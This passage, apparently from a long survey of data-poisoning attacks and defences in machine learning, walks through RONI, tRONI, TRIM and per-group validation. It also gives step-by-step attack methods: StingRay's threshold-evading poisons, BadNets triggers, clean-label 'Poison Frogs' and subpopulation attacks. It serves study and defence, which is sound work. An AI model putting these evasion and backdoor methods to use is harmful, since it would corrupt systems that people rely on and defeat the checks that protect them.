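One changed verdict is rarely enough to reject a candidate. With the limit of −1.2 from the earlier example, a candidate is rejected only if it makes the filter classify at least four fewer legitimate messages correctly across the three sets. A poison that affects one legitimate message in 40 would be rejected only about half the time. One message in 40 is a large effect for a targeted attacker, who may care about a single email.

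A larger validation set would reduce this problem but require more correctly labeled messages. If a poison changes 0.1% of verdicts on legitimate mail, the defender needs 1,000 legitimate messages in the validation sets to expect one changed verdict. The filter also has to reclassify them all for every candidate.

### How many models the defender has to train

One trial of the 2010 test covers 1,000 candidates and 50 calibration messages. Each of these 1,050 messages needs an after classifier for each of the three pairs:

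(1,000 + 50) × 3 = 3,150 after classifiers

The defender also needs three "before" classifiers, one per pair, and reuses them for every message. Barreno and colleagues ran five trials on each of 20 splits of the mail, so testing the ordinary messages alone required about 315,000 "after" classifiers.

When they discuss the cost, they say that they add each message to five classifiers, but they describe only three pairs of sets. The five may be a mistaken reference to the five trials, or it may be left over from the 2008 test, which used five draws. With five pairs, one trial would need 5 classifiers trained before a message is added and 5,250 trained after.

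In the experiments, RONI increased training time by two orders of magnitude, and the count above implies a similar increase. Each after classifier trains on 101 messages, so 3,150 of them process 318,150 messages, and the before classifiers process another 300. Without screening, the filter would process each of the 1,000 candidates once. Screening multiplies the training work by about 320, not counting the time to classify the validation messages.

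Barreno and colleagues call their program unoptimised and point out that the work can run in parallel, since no after classifier depends on another. Nelson notes that SpamBayes reaches the same model whether it trains on all messages at once or one at a time, so the defender can copy the before classifier and add the candidate's words to its counts instead of retraining on all 101 messages. That reduces the training work in one trial from 318,450 messages to 3,450. The after classifiers still have to make 315,000 classifications of validation messages, so most of the remaining time goes into checking the models.

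The shortcut should also work for some other spam filters. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a textbook chapter on the SpamBayes attacks, lists BogoFilter, SpamAssassin's learning component and Thunderbird's spam filter as all using the same learning algorithm as SpamBayes. Neural networks have no comparable way to add one example exactly, so later researchers looked for faster ways to estimate an example's effect.

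Whether the test is worth using despite its drawbacks depends on how likely an attack is, which Barreno and colleagues leave open. Nelson's thesis offers some evidence that the threat was real. It reproduces emails that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, most of them long strings of unrelated, uncommon words with no advertisement. Nelson thought these might be attempts to poison their filters, but he had not seen enough of them to affect a large commercial service such as Gmail.

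### New kinds of honest mail

Barreno and colleagues also worried that RONI might slow down learning. When a user correctly labels a new type of spam, the test may reject it because it looks very different from earlier spam and more like some of the legitimate mail.

Suppose a user receives the first of a series of fake bank notices and marks it as spam. The filter trains on it, and words such as "account" and "statement" become more suspicious. The validation sets contain some real bank notices, which the filter now gets wrong, but no fake ones, so the count of caught spam doesn't rise. RONI therefore measures only harm and rejects the email. It can't detect the benefit of training on this email, just as it can't detect the harm of a focused attack, because the validation sets contain no messages of the kind affected.

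The problem can also perpetuate itself. A rejected email never joins the training mail, so the next trial still draws its sets from mail without fake bank notices, and the second fake notice will probably be rejected too. Adding a few fake notices to the validation sets wouldn't necessarily help. The calibrated rule rejects a candidate if either count falls too far, so catching more spam can't make up for misclassifying real bank notices. A person would have to check some of the new messages and add them to the training mail without a test.

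Barreno and colleagues say this effect is hard to quantify and may or may not matter in practice. They drew the candidates and the initial training set at random from the same collection, so any new type of spam that appeared during the collection period could turn up in both. Their false rejection rates therefore don't measure the effect. A spam filter in use screens this week's mail with validation sets from earlier weeks, so it may reject more than 3.1% of honestly labelled spam.

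## 2012 to 2018: Poisons optimised against the learner and kept below the threshold

The attackers in the spam experiments chose their words by common sense. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, computed a poison instead. A support vector machine sorts items into two classes by drawing a boundary that stays as far as possible from the training points on either side. The attacker collects a validation set and looks for the training point that makes the machine do worst on it. Write f for the machine trained with the poison x_c, and give each validation item x_k a label y_k of +1 or −1. The attacker maximises

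L(x_c) = Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k))

An item adds nothing to the sum if f places it well on the correct side of the boundary, and it adds more the further f places it on the wrong side.

The attacker copies a point from one class and gives the copy the other class's label. The attacker then moves the copy in small steps in whichever direction raises L fastest, updating the machine after each step. Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poison raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%.

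RONI would probably catch such a poison, although Biggio and colleagues didn't test this. The attacker maximises the loss on held-out data, which is close to what RONI measures, and a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate means ten more errors on a validation set of 100. The attack also requires control over the poison's label. They point out that a spammer can send any message but can't guarantee how the recipient will label it.

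### RONI and TRIM on poisoned regression data

*Manipulating Machine Learning* applies the same kind of optimisation to linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of an item's features. The attacker can now choose both the features of each poison and the number paired with them. The researchers took 1,400 records from each of three datasets, covering doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates and house prices. They split the records equally between training, validation and testing, then added poisons until these made up between 4% and 20% of the training data. At 20%, the attack changed half of the predicted warfarin doses by 139% or more.

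For RONI, they used validation sets of 50 records and kept the points that did best on average over five trials. They also tried five sizes for the training set T, from 25 records up to the number of clean records.

RONI did not consistently help. On house-price data, the attack made the average squared error of ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights, about 60 times as large. Screening with RONI made the error 18% higher than with no defence. The researchers explain that RONI can identify only points with a large effect on the model. Each of these poisons resembled the honest records and, unlike a dictionary email, had a small effect.

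That explains why RONI didn't help. It also did harm, probably because it discarded honest records, which raised the share of poisons among those left. A contaminated validation set would have made this worse. If the defender drew 50 validation records from data that was 20% poison, about 10 would be poisons, and an honest record that pulled the model away from those 10 would look harmful.

The researchers compared RONI with their own method, TRIM, which needs no validation set. Suppose the defender believes that n of the training points are clean. TRIM then works as follows:

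1. Choose n points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Measure how far the model's prediction is from the recorded value for every training point, including those left out.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total error on the chosen points stops falling.

Like the loss-based filter described earlier, TRIM removes points that the model fits badly. But it refits the model after each removal, so poisons removed in one round don't affect which points it removes next. In all the tests with ridge regression and LASSO, a similar model, TRIM's error was at most 1% higher than that of a model trained on clean data. TRIM was also much faster than RONI, taking 0.02 seconds on average on the house-price data, compared with 15.69 for RONI.

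In the headline comparison, TRIM reduced the error by a factor of 71 relative to RONI. This figure seems to come from the house-price test, since raising an error of 60.22 times the original by a further 18.11% gives 71.13 times the original. Most of the gap therefore comes from the attack's damage, which RONI failed to undo.

TRIM also takes the number of poisons as an input, which a real defender would have to guess. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested guesses between 0% and 10% of the data and found that TRIM depends heavily on a correct guess. Guessing too low leaves some poisons in the training set, while guessing too high makes TRIM discard clean points that the model may need. TRIM's advantage over RONI may therefore be smaller in practice.

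### How StingRay builds its poisons

The regression attack got past RONI without trying to stay below a threshold. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes StingRay, a targeted attack that does try to stay below one. Its victims include Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that uses a linear support vector machine. Drebin represents each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions the app requests and the web addresses in its code. The attacker has written a malicious app, the target, and wants Drebin to classify it as harmless.

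The simplest poison would be a copy of the target labelled as harmless, but the attacker doesn't control the labels. Drebin's labels come from the antivirus programs on VirusTotal. StingRay therefore starts from apps that already have the right label:

1. Train a local classifier on whatever training data is available to the attacker.
2. Pick a harmless app that lies within a set distance of the target, measured by their features.
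3. Copy a few of the target's features into it. In the malware experiments, the attacker copied ten.
4. Estimate the altered app's negative impact, and discard the app if the estimate exceeds a limit that the attacker has chosen.
5. Add the app to the poisons, retrain the local classifier and test it on the target. Go back to step 2 until there are enough poisons and the classifier passes the target, or until the number of poisons reaches a maximum.
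6. Compare the local classifier's overall performance before and after poisoning. Abandon the attack if performance has fallen too far or the classifier still catches the target.

Each poison copies a different random selection of the target's features, whether or not they are suspicious, and is labelled "harmless". A single poison may change the classifier very little, but together the poisons teach it that the target's features belong to harmless apps.

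Steps 2 and 3 remove the need to control labels only if the altered apps keep the originals' labels. To check this, Suciu and colleagues built 19,632 such apps and sent them to VirusTotal. They set aside 7,785 whose originals VirusTotal now considered malicious, probably because antivirus programs had improved since Drebin's labels were assigned. VirusTotal still judged 89% of the remaining 11,847 harmless. The attacker therefore gets the desired label most of the time, but must use weaker poisons. An app with more of the target's features would move the classifier further, but would also be more likely to be labelled malicious.

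In step 4, the attacker runs much the same test as the defender, training classifiers on small subsets of the data with and without the altered apps and comparing them. Suciu and colleagues define negative impact in two ways. In the main text, it is the difference in loss caused by a poison, measured on the attacker's own sample of training data. This is close to what RONI measures on a validation set. In an appendix, the attacker discards a poison if it changes the prediction on the target by too much, which is close to what tRONI, described below, measures on one known target.

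A poison could pass one of these checks and fail the other. For example, an app that changed the verdict on the target on its own might have almost no effect on the rest of the attacker's sample. The malware experiments set the limit at 50%, which suggests that they used the second definition. A limit that high would hardly restrict a fall in overall performance, but it would make sense for the share of small classifiers that change their verdict on the target.

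### Iterative RONI and tRONI

The calibrated version of RONI from 2010 set its threshold using an initial training set that contained no attack. Suciu and colleagues thought it more realistic to assume that the defender has no clean held-out data, so they used an iterative version of RONI that Saini had suggested in his 2008 thesis. The defender starts with a high threshold, which rejects only the most harmful points, and then retests the remaining points with progressively lower thresholds. Each round of removals makes the training set cleaner, which lets the defender look for smaller effects.

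They also built a version called target-aware RONI, or tRONI, for a defender who has already found one misclassified item and knows its correct label. The defender draws n small training sets and makes sure that a classifier trained on each one gets the target right. For each candidate z, the defender adds z to all n sets, retrains the classifiers and calculates

r(z) = (number of classifiers that now misclassify the target) / n

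The defender rejects z if r(z) is above the current threshold. Suppose 6 of 20 classifiers misclassify the target after training on z, so r(z) is 0.30. The defender keeps z in a first round with a threshold of 0.40 and rejects it in a later round with a threshold of 0.25.

This removes RONI's main weakness against targeted attacks, because the test uses the item on which the damage appears. But the defender has to know about the damage first, so tRONI can't protect the first victim. It can help clean the training data after an attack has worked, for example when someone reports that a malicious app got through. Like RONI, it tests points one at a time.

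### How the defences did

Suciu and colleagues attacked Drebin and three other systems. One recognises objects in small photographs. Another uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities attackers will exploit. The last uses signs such as blacklisted network addresses to predict which organisations will suffer a data breach. The attacker can't add training points to the last two systems but can alter existing ones, for instance by posting tweets about vulnerabilities similar to the target.

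The next table shows how often the attack worked and how often each defence repaired it. A defence repaired the attack if the system classified the target correctly again after screening. Performance is a score that combines false alarms and misses, given as a fraction of the clean system's score.

| System | Average number of poisons | Attacks that worked | Repaired by RONI | Performance after RONI | Repaired by tRONI | Performance after tRONI |
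|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 77 | 50% | 0% | 0.98 | 15% | 0.98 |
| Exploits | 7 | 6% | 0% | 0.97 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Data breaches | 18 | 34% | no result | no result | 20% | 0.96 |

The attack hardly affected overall performance, which stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 on these three systems. RONI therefore had little to detect, and it found none of the poisons aimed at the malware detector or the exploit predictor.

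tRONI did best on exploits. The attacker could change only the features that came from Twitter and used just seven poisons on average, so removing a few of them could be enough to repair the damage. But the repair cost a third of the system's performance. An honest training point can also push a classifier towards the wrong answer on the target. If a vulnerability closely resembles the target and nobody has exploited it, it teaches the system that the target is safe too, and tRONI can't distinguish it from a poison.

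On data breaches, tRONI did worse than the older method, in which models trained on different time slices vote. Voting repaired 55% of the attacks and left performance at 0.91. Suciu and colleagues say voting suited this task because its features describe changes over time.

Neither version of RONI was practical for the image classifier, because each round would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks. The attack fooled this classifier in 70% of cases with an average of 16 poisons.

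### How far the evidence goes

The zero for RONI on malware comes from only 97 attacks. The attack succeeded in about half of 1,717 attempts, so the defences were tested on roughly one in nine of the successful attacks. RONI timed out on the others because it often failed to build small training sets on which the classifier predicted correctly. Malicious apps make up only 4.5% of the Drebin data, so a random set of 100 apps would contain four or five, which may be too few to learn from.

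The 97 attacks are the cases in which RONI finished, and these may differ from the rest. If they were a random sample, zero repairs would suggest a true repair rate below about 3%. Ordinary RONI consistently timed out on the breach predictor, so we learn nothing about it from that case.

These results are harder to compare with those of 2010 because the defender had no clean validation set. A defender with trusted data might have done better, but probably not by much. In the 2010 experiments, RONI had clean data and still rejected at most a quarter of the focused attack emails, which were also aimed at a single target.

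The tests of the defences give the attacker full knowledge of the victim's features, learning method and training data. In separate experiments, Suciu and colleagues measured how much this knowledge matters. An attacker who knew 60% of Drebin's features succeeded in 12% of cases instead of 50%. An attacker who knew all the features, but had to use about 44,000 other apps in place of the victim's training data, succeeded in 29%. These experiments left out the negative-impact check, so they don't show whether a less informed attacker can estimate a poison's effect well enough to keep it below the defender's threshold.

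### The cost of a lower threshold

A defender can respond to weaker poisons by lowering the threshold. Suciu and colleagues tested this by grouping poisons against Drebin according to the attacker's estimate of their negative impact. Both RONI and tRONI missed most of the poisons with a low estimated impact. As the threshold fell, the number of poisons detected rose roughly linearly, and tRONI found more than RONI, but both methods also rejected more honest data.

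Even a small rise in false rejections can outnumber the poisons the defender catches. Drebin's training set has about 74,000 apps, and attacks used 77 poisons on average. If a lower threshold rejects another 1% of unpoisoned apps, the defender loses about 740 apps to catch at most 77 poisons.

The attacker can then lower the limit in step 4 and use weaker poisons. This takes more work, because the attacker needs more of them to change the target's classification, and each one may require a new app or a new set of tweets. The attacker also can't be sure of staying below RONI's threshold. RONI caught some poisons that the attacker had estimated to be below it, because the estimate was based on a sample of the training data and was wrong. A careful attacker would leave a larger margin for error, which requires even more poisons.

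### Small separate effects and a large joint effect

A simple learner shows how harmful points can all pass the test. Suppose that every item is a single number and the learner flags any item above the mean of its training data. The clean training points have a mean of 0, so the learner flags a target at 0.15. To get the target passed, the attacker has to raise the mean above 0.15.

The defender tests each candidate by adding it to 99 clean points, and rejects it if the mean moves by more than 0.05. A candidate at 2 gives

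(99 × 0 + 2) / 100 = 0.02

The defender admits it. The attacker now submits 100 points at 2, and the defender tests each one separately against the same clean points. All 100 get the same result and join a training set of 1,000 clean points:

(1,000 × 0 + 100 × 2) / 1,100 = 0.18

The mean has passed 0.15, so the learner no longer flags the target. All 100 test results were correct, but the defender had measured the effect of poison that made up 1% of the data, and the attacker supplied 9%. A defender who tested ten of these candidates together would have seen the mean move by 0.18, which is one reason to test points in groups.

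To see how lowering the threshold affects the same learner, suppose that the honest points follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and that the attacker places every poison as far out as the threshold allows.

| Rejection threshold | Furthest point admitted | Poisons needed to pass the target | Honest points rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 31 | almost none |
| 0.02 | 2 | 82 | 5% |
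| 0.01 | 1 | 177 | 32% |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | about 3,000 | 84% |

At a threshold of 0.0015, the attack fails however many poisons are added, because the mean can't move beyond the poisons. But that threshold also rejects 88% of the honest points. A threshold that rejects few honest points makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

The example leaves out much of what makes StingRay effective. The example's learner has only one number to adjust, so the attack also changes the verdict on every item between 0 and 0.18, or about 7% of the honest ones. The defender could notice this by checking the finished model on clean data. Drebin has hundreds of thousands of features, so an attacker can change the verdict on one unusual combination of them and leave most other apps unaffected. StingRay also needed much less poison, perhaps because few honest apps resembled the target closely enough to counteract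 it. Its 77 apps made up about 0.1% of Drebin's training data.

Each poison in the example also has an effect that doesn't depend much on the others. In a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the joint effect of a group of poisons can be much larger or smaller than the sum of their individual effects. The defender in the example also has an advantage over RONI, because a mean reflects even the smallest shift, while RONI counts only changed classifications.

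### Limiting each point's influence

Anomaly filters, like RONI, are weak against poisons that act in combination. Koh and colleagues designed groups of poisons in which the filter classed every point as normal. With only 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

A defender can instead admit every point and limit how much any of them can change the model. Regularisation does this by penalising large parameters. But Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation can make a model more vulnerable, because the model becomes less able to fit the small group of poisons.

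Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that defenders shouldn't rely on finding and removing poisons, since RONI can stop some indiscriminate attacks but failed against StingRay. Two of them had also worked on StingRay, so this isn't an independent assessment of RONI. Their defence instead limits how much each training example can influence the model. During training, it caps the size of each example's gradient, which is used to adjust the model's parameters, and adds random noise to the gradients.

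This defence halved the performance lost to randomly flipped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poison, but it did little against a strong indiscriminate attack that was considered unrealistic. Against a targeted attack with several poisons, it forced the attacker to add more.

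## From 2017: Neural-network poisons that leave overall accuracy unchanged

Testing candidates in groups would expose poisons that do little harm individually, but it would still miss attacks whose poisons, even combined, damage only a narrow set of inputs. From 2017, researchers built several such attacks against neural networks.

### How an average hides narrow damage

Suppose an attack affects a share p of the inputs that a model will meet and leaves the rest alone. The model's overall accuracy is

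A = p A₁ + (1 − p) A₀

where A₁ is its accuracy on the affected inputs and A₀ is its accuracy on all the others. If the attack lowers A₁ by h and doesn't change A₀, overall accuracy falls by

p × h

If p is 0.5%, and the model goes from getting all of those inputs right to getting all of them wrong, overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point.

A defender with a random validation set of 100 items will often see no fall in accuracy. The chance that the set contains no affected input is 0.995^100, or about 61%, and the chance that it contains exactly one is another 30%. With the threshold of 3 items from the first worked example, the defender would reject the whole batch of poisons only if V contained at least four affected inputs, which would happen about once in 600 tries.

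When the attacker targets a single input, as in the focused spam attack, p is smaller still. For a backdoor, p is practically zero on clean validation data, because ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger.

Real attacks usually do some accidental damage as well. If accuracy on the other inputs falls by c, the total fall is

p × h + (1 − p) × c

Since 1 − p is close to 1, even a small c can outweigh a large h. A validation set may therefore reveal an attack by its side effects even when the intended damage doesn't show up.

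### Backdoors

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a user who pays someone else to train a network. The user measures the finished network's accuracy on private validation data and accepts the network if it reaches a fixed target. This amounts to testing all the poisons at once, but without comparing the result with a clean model's.

Their first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attacker copied randomly chosen training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy and gave it a wrong label. In one version, marked copies of one digit were labeled as another, and Gu and colleagues tried all 90 possible pairs. A network trained without the attack misclassified 0.5% of clean test images. The backdoored networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and some were slightly lower. When the test images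 contained the bright pixel, the networks produced the attacker's chosen label at least 99.9% of the time. The attack still worked when marked images made up 10% of the training data, a large share by later standards. The attacker also controlled the training settings and sometimes had to adjust them.

The second target was a US traffic-sign detector trained on 8,612 images. The attacker pasted a small sticker onto pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs.

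| Sticker | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | 88.3% | n/a |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The network with the flower backdoor scored higher on clean signs than the network trained without poisons, so a marginal-impact test on those signs would have favoured keeping the poisons. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

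A network can learn the trigger almost separately from its ordinary task. In the traffic-sign detector, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that responded only when a sticker was present. Hong and colleagues call this feature insertion, because the model learns an extra feature from the poisons and classifies inputs without that feature as usual. Ordinary images with wrong labels, by contrast, contradict what the model learns from the clean images.

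Backdoors of this kind also work on sound, and with far less poison. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) attacked a network that sorts one-second recordings into 12 classes, such as "left", "stop" and a mixed class of other words. They added a quiet clap to a tenth of the mixed-class recordings and labelled them "left". This poisoned about 5,400 of the 85,511 training recordings, or 6%. The trained network classified 99.75% of mixed-class test recordings with a clap as "left".

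Thebaud and colleagues tested how many poisons the attack needed by keeping different numbers of them and training again. A few dozen were enough to raise the success rate sharply. Accuracy stayed at about 94.7% (±0.57 percentage points) however many poisons remained, compared with 94.56% for an unpoisoned network.

The study also shows what happens when the test data do contain the trigger. Thebaud and colleagues added claps to every mixed-class recording in a second test set, which made p 8.2%. Accuracy on this set was 86.91%, a fall of 7.65 points. Dividing 7.65 by 0.082 gives an h of about 93 points, which is what one would expect if the network had got about 93% of those recordings right before and now got almost none. A defender who knew about the clap would have seen the damage immediately. (The stable 94.7% must come from recordings without claps, since it would otherwise have fallen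 as well.)

### A single target and correctly labelled poisons

A backdoor attacker has to alter the input later, by adding a sticker or a clap. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, removed this requirement, and their attacker doesn't control any labels either. The attacker picks a target image t, such as a particular fish, and an ordinary image b from another class, such as a dog. The poison is the image x that minimises

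‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β ‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes from x just before its final layer. The first term makes the poison's f values similar to the fish's, and the second keeps the poison looking like the dog to people. β sets the balance between them. A person who sees the poison correctly labels it "dog". When the network learns to classify the poison as a dog, it tends to classify the fish as a dog too, because their f values are similar.

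Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network pretrained on a large image collection. They retrained only the final layer, using 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image, which made up 0.06% of the data. They repeated the attack with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and it succeeded every time. Test accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at most.

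A drop of 0.2 points on 1,099 images is about two more errors. One of these is presumably the target, so the attack caused about one other error. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that defences that measure a training example's effect on performance, such as the 2010 version of RONI, won't work here. That seems likely but doesn't quite follow from their figures, because RONI trains on much smaller sets, in which one poison has more influence and might cause more errors on other images.

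The setting also partly explains the perfect success rate. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could always fit the poison too, and the attacker knew the rest of the network exactly. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a smaller network, one poison was no longer enough, because training adjusted the earlier layers to separate the poison from the target. With about 50 poisons, each blended with a faint copy of the target, the attack made the network mistake a chosen bird for a dog about 60% of the time.

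Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, reduced the knowledge an attacker needs by designing poisons that also work on networks the attacker has not seen, and notes that these attacks are no easier to detect from overall performance than earlier ones. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful attack using correctly labelled poisons against networks trained from scratch.

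### Attacks on a subgroup

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, aimed between these extremes. Their attacker wants a network to fail on one kind of natural input, including examples that nobody has collected yet. The attacker doesn't know the victim's training data but has a similar dataset, and in most of the experiments also knows the type of network. The strongest version of the attack has four steps:

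1. Train a network on the similar dataset and record the numbers that its last hidden layer computes for each item.
2. Sort the items into 100 clusters according to those numbers.
3. Choose a cluster to attack.
4. Copy items from that cluster, give them all the same wrong label and add them to the victim's training data.

Jagielski and colleagues measure the attack by what they call target damage and collateral damage, which are h and c in the formula above. The table shows averages for the five clusters that the attack hurt most, with one poison for each training item in the cluster. In the last column, p is the poisons' share of the training data.

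| Task | Poisons | Share of training data | Target damage (h) | Collateral damage (c) | p × h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, small network | 121 | 0.48% | 32.7 points | 1.4 points | 0.16 points |
| Small photographs, large network | 181 | 0.72% | 61.6 points | 1.3 points | 0.45 points |
| Gender from faces, large network | 38 | 0.54% | 38.5 points | 2.9 points | 0.21 points |
| Film reviews, large network | 136 | 1.09% | 12.9 points | 0.53 points | 0.14 points |

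In every row, the collateral damage lowers overall accuracy more than the intended damage does. A defender who tested the whole batch on a large validation set might therefore notice a fall of one to three points, but most of it would come from inputs the attacker wasn't targeting, so it would reveal little about the attacker's aim. Even this fall can disappear. When Jagielski and colleagues retrained only the last layers of the film-review network, collateral damage was slightly negative, although the attack was also weak.

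These are the worst of many clusters, and most were harder to attack. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also found that vulnerability varied widely between subgroups of a census dataset, even under the strongest known attacks.

The 2021 revision of the subgroup paper tests several defences but not RONI. TRIM, which repeatedly discards the training items that the model fits worst, cut the damage to one cluster of faces from 48 points to −2 but raised it on another from 24 points to 26. Such an increase can happen when the poisons in a cluster outweigh the honest items, because the model then fits the honest items badly and TRIM discards them. Activation clustering, which looks for unusual groups in the network's internal activations, found every poison in one attack on the face data. It also discarded a quarter of the training set, and the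 damage fell only from 22 points to 19.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners can't resist such attacks. Suppose the data consist of k separate subgroups, and the learner gives each subgroup whichever of two labels is more common among its training points. If there are n training points, the smallest subgroup has at most n/k. The attacker copies those points with the opposite label, and the learner can't distinguish the originals from the copies using the data. If the smallest subgroup makes up 1% of the population and the learner has 1,000 training points, 20 poisons are enough with a probability above 99%.

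The proof applies to neural networks only to the extent that they treat subgroups separately. In the experiments, many clusters survived the attacks and no cluster's accuracy fell to zero, so neural networks fit the proof imperfectly. The proof also assumes that the defender has no outside information. A validation set with trusted labels is outside information, so the proof does not rule out better validation.

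### Larger validation sets

Collecting more validation data helps a defender only if the larger set makes the attack stand out from ordinary variation. Retraining a neural network changes some of its answers even when the new data are honest. Suppose retraining switches 2% of items between right and wrong, half in each direction. The table compares this variation with an attack with p at 0.5% and total failure.

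| Size of V | Chance of no affected items | Average loss from the attack | Standard deviation from honest retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 0.5 items | 1.4 items |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 5 items | 4.5 items |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 50 items | 14 items |

With 1,000 items, V almost certainly contains some affected ones, but their effect is no larger than an ordinary fluctuation. The defender needs about 7,200 labelled items for the average loss to reach three standard deviations, the limit RONI used in 2010.

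In practice the variation can be larger. In the speech study, the accuracy of networks trained with 54 remaining poisons had a standard deviation of 0.57 points on a test set of nearly 5,000 recordings, which is more than the half-point loss the defender is looking for. More validation data wouldn't remove the part of this variation that comes from real differences between the trained networks, so the defender would have to train many networks and average the results. At this level of variation, that means about 24 networks with the suspect batch and 24 without. Training and testing two of these networks took about an hour, so checking one batch would take about a day.

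The defender needs to know only that V contains the affected inputs in their usual proportion, not what the attacker wants. Backdoor attacks don't meet this condition, and a random sample will hardly ever include the single image an attacker has chosen to target.

### Validation by class or subgroup

The damage is easier to see if the defender measures accuracy separately in a smaller group. If the group makes up a share q of all inputs and contains all the affected ones, accuracy within it falls by (p / q) × h.

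In one attack on small photographs, 126 poisons (0.5% of the training data) lowered accuracy on a cluster by 74 percentage points. This would lower overall accuracy by only 0.37 points. The photographs fall into ten equal classes, so if the whole cluster belonged to one class, accuracy in that class would fall by 3.7 points. A defender who measured accuracy on exactly that cluster would see the full 74-point drop.

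This per-class check needs no extra knowledge, because validation data already includes class labels. It would have given some warning of the traffic-sign backdoors. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points with the bomb sticker and by 3.6 points with the flower, even though average accuracy rose with the flower. But the check would have detected only a side effect of the backdoor, which a more careful attacker can avoid. When Gu and colleagues trained a network to read every marked digit as the next digit up, the largest rise in any class's error on clean images was from 0.2% to 0.4%.

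Jagielski and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a diverse and carefully annotated validation set might expose their attacks on smaller subgroups. They add that the defender would have to know which subgroups an attacker might choose. Age, sex and ethnicity are obvious candidates for a face dataset, but clustering can also produce groups that don't fit such categories neatly, such as one in the paper that consisted mostly of bearded men and men with darker skin.

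A defender could instead use the attacker's method and cluster trusted data by the network's internal activations. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a later study of subgroup attacks, also defines subgroups this way. The defender has an advantage, because the attacker has to guess how the victim's network will group the data. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the clusters with a different type of network from the victim's, average damage to the five worst-hit subgroups fell from 62 points to 16. But the defender's clusters may not match the attacker's, and if several of them split the attacked group, each shows only part of the damage.

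Measuring accuracy on small groups also requires enough labelled items from each group. When photographs were divided into 400 clusters, some clusters had no members in a test set of 10,000. In the face data, accuracy on Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%, and the fall was 40 points at all three amounts of poison. Such a round and constant figure suggests that the test set contained only a few of these faces.

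Another difficulty is that each additional group checked gives a clean candidate another chance to fail. Suppose the defender checks 100 groups of 25 items each and rejects a candidate that causes too many new errors in any group. Suppose also that after retraining with a clean candidate, each item the network used to get right has an independent 1% chance of becoming an error.

| New errors that lead to rejection | Chance of failing in one given group | Chance of failing in at least one of 100 |
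|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% |

With 100 groups, a limit of two errors per group rejects nearly every candidate, though it seems strict but reasonable for a single group. A limit of four rejects about 1% of honest candidates. It would still easily catch an attack that caused 62 points of damage in one group (about 15 errors out of 25), but it would miss one that caused 15 points almost half the time. An attacker can therefore accept less damage, or use fewer poisons, so that the resulting errors are hard to distinguish from those that honest candidates produce by chance.

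### Checks on inputs known to be sensitive

For some inputs, the defender can guess what an attacker would want. The operator of a traffic-sign detector can collect extra pictures of stop signs, and a company that uses face recognition at its entrance can test the system on the faces of people it has banned. These checks need far fewer items than a search through every subgroup, and they produce fewer false alarms because the defender runs fewer tests.

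The defender has to guess the target precisely, though. The attack on the fish left almost every other fish in the test set unaffected, so a defender who checked fish in general would have seen little effect. Testing several photographs of the same object might help, but only if the damage extends to photographs that the attacker didn't use. tRONI requires no guess because it runs after someone reports a misclassified item, and later methods use estimates of each training point's influence to look for an unknown target.

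To find a backdoor this way, the defender has to reproduce the trigger. Testing a model on many clean stop signs doesn't show how it classifies stop signs with a flower sticker. For the simplest digit backdoor, triggered by a single bright pixel, the defender could try every possibility, since an MNIST image has only 784 pixels. If the trigger can be any combination of four bright pixels, there are about 15.6 billion possibilities.

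## From 2017: Testing whole sources and clients instead of single points

If a defender tested candidates in random groups, most of the data in each group would be honest and would dilute the poison. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues therefore grouped training points by provenance, the record of where each point came from, such as a sensor, a firmware version or a user account. They assumed that an attacker can take over some sources but not all, so the poison is concentrated in a few groups.

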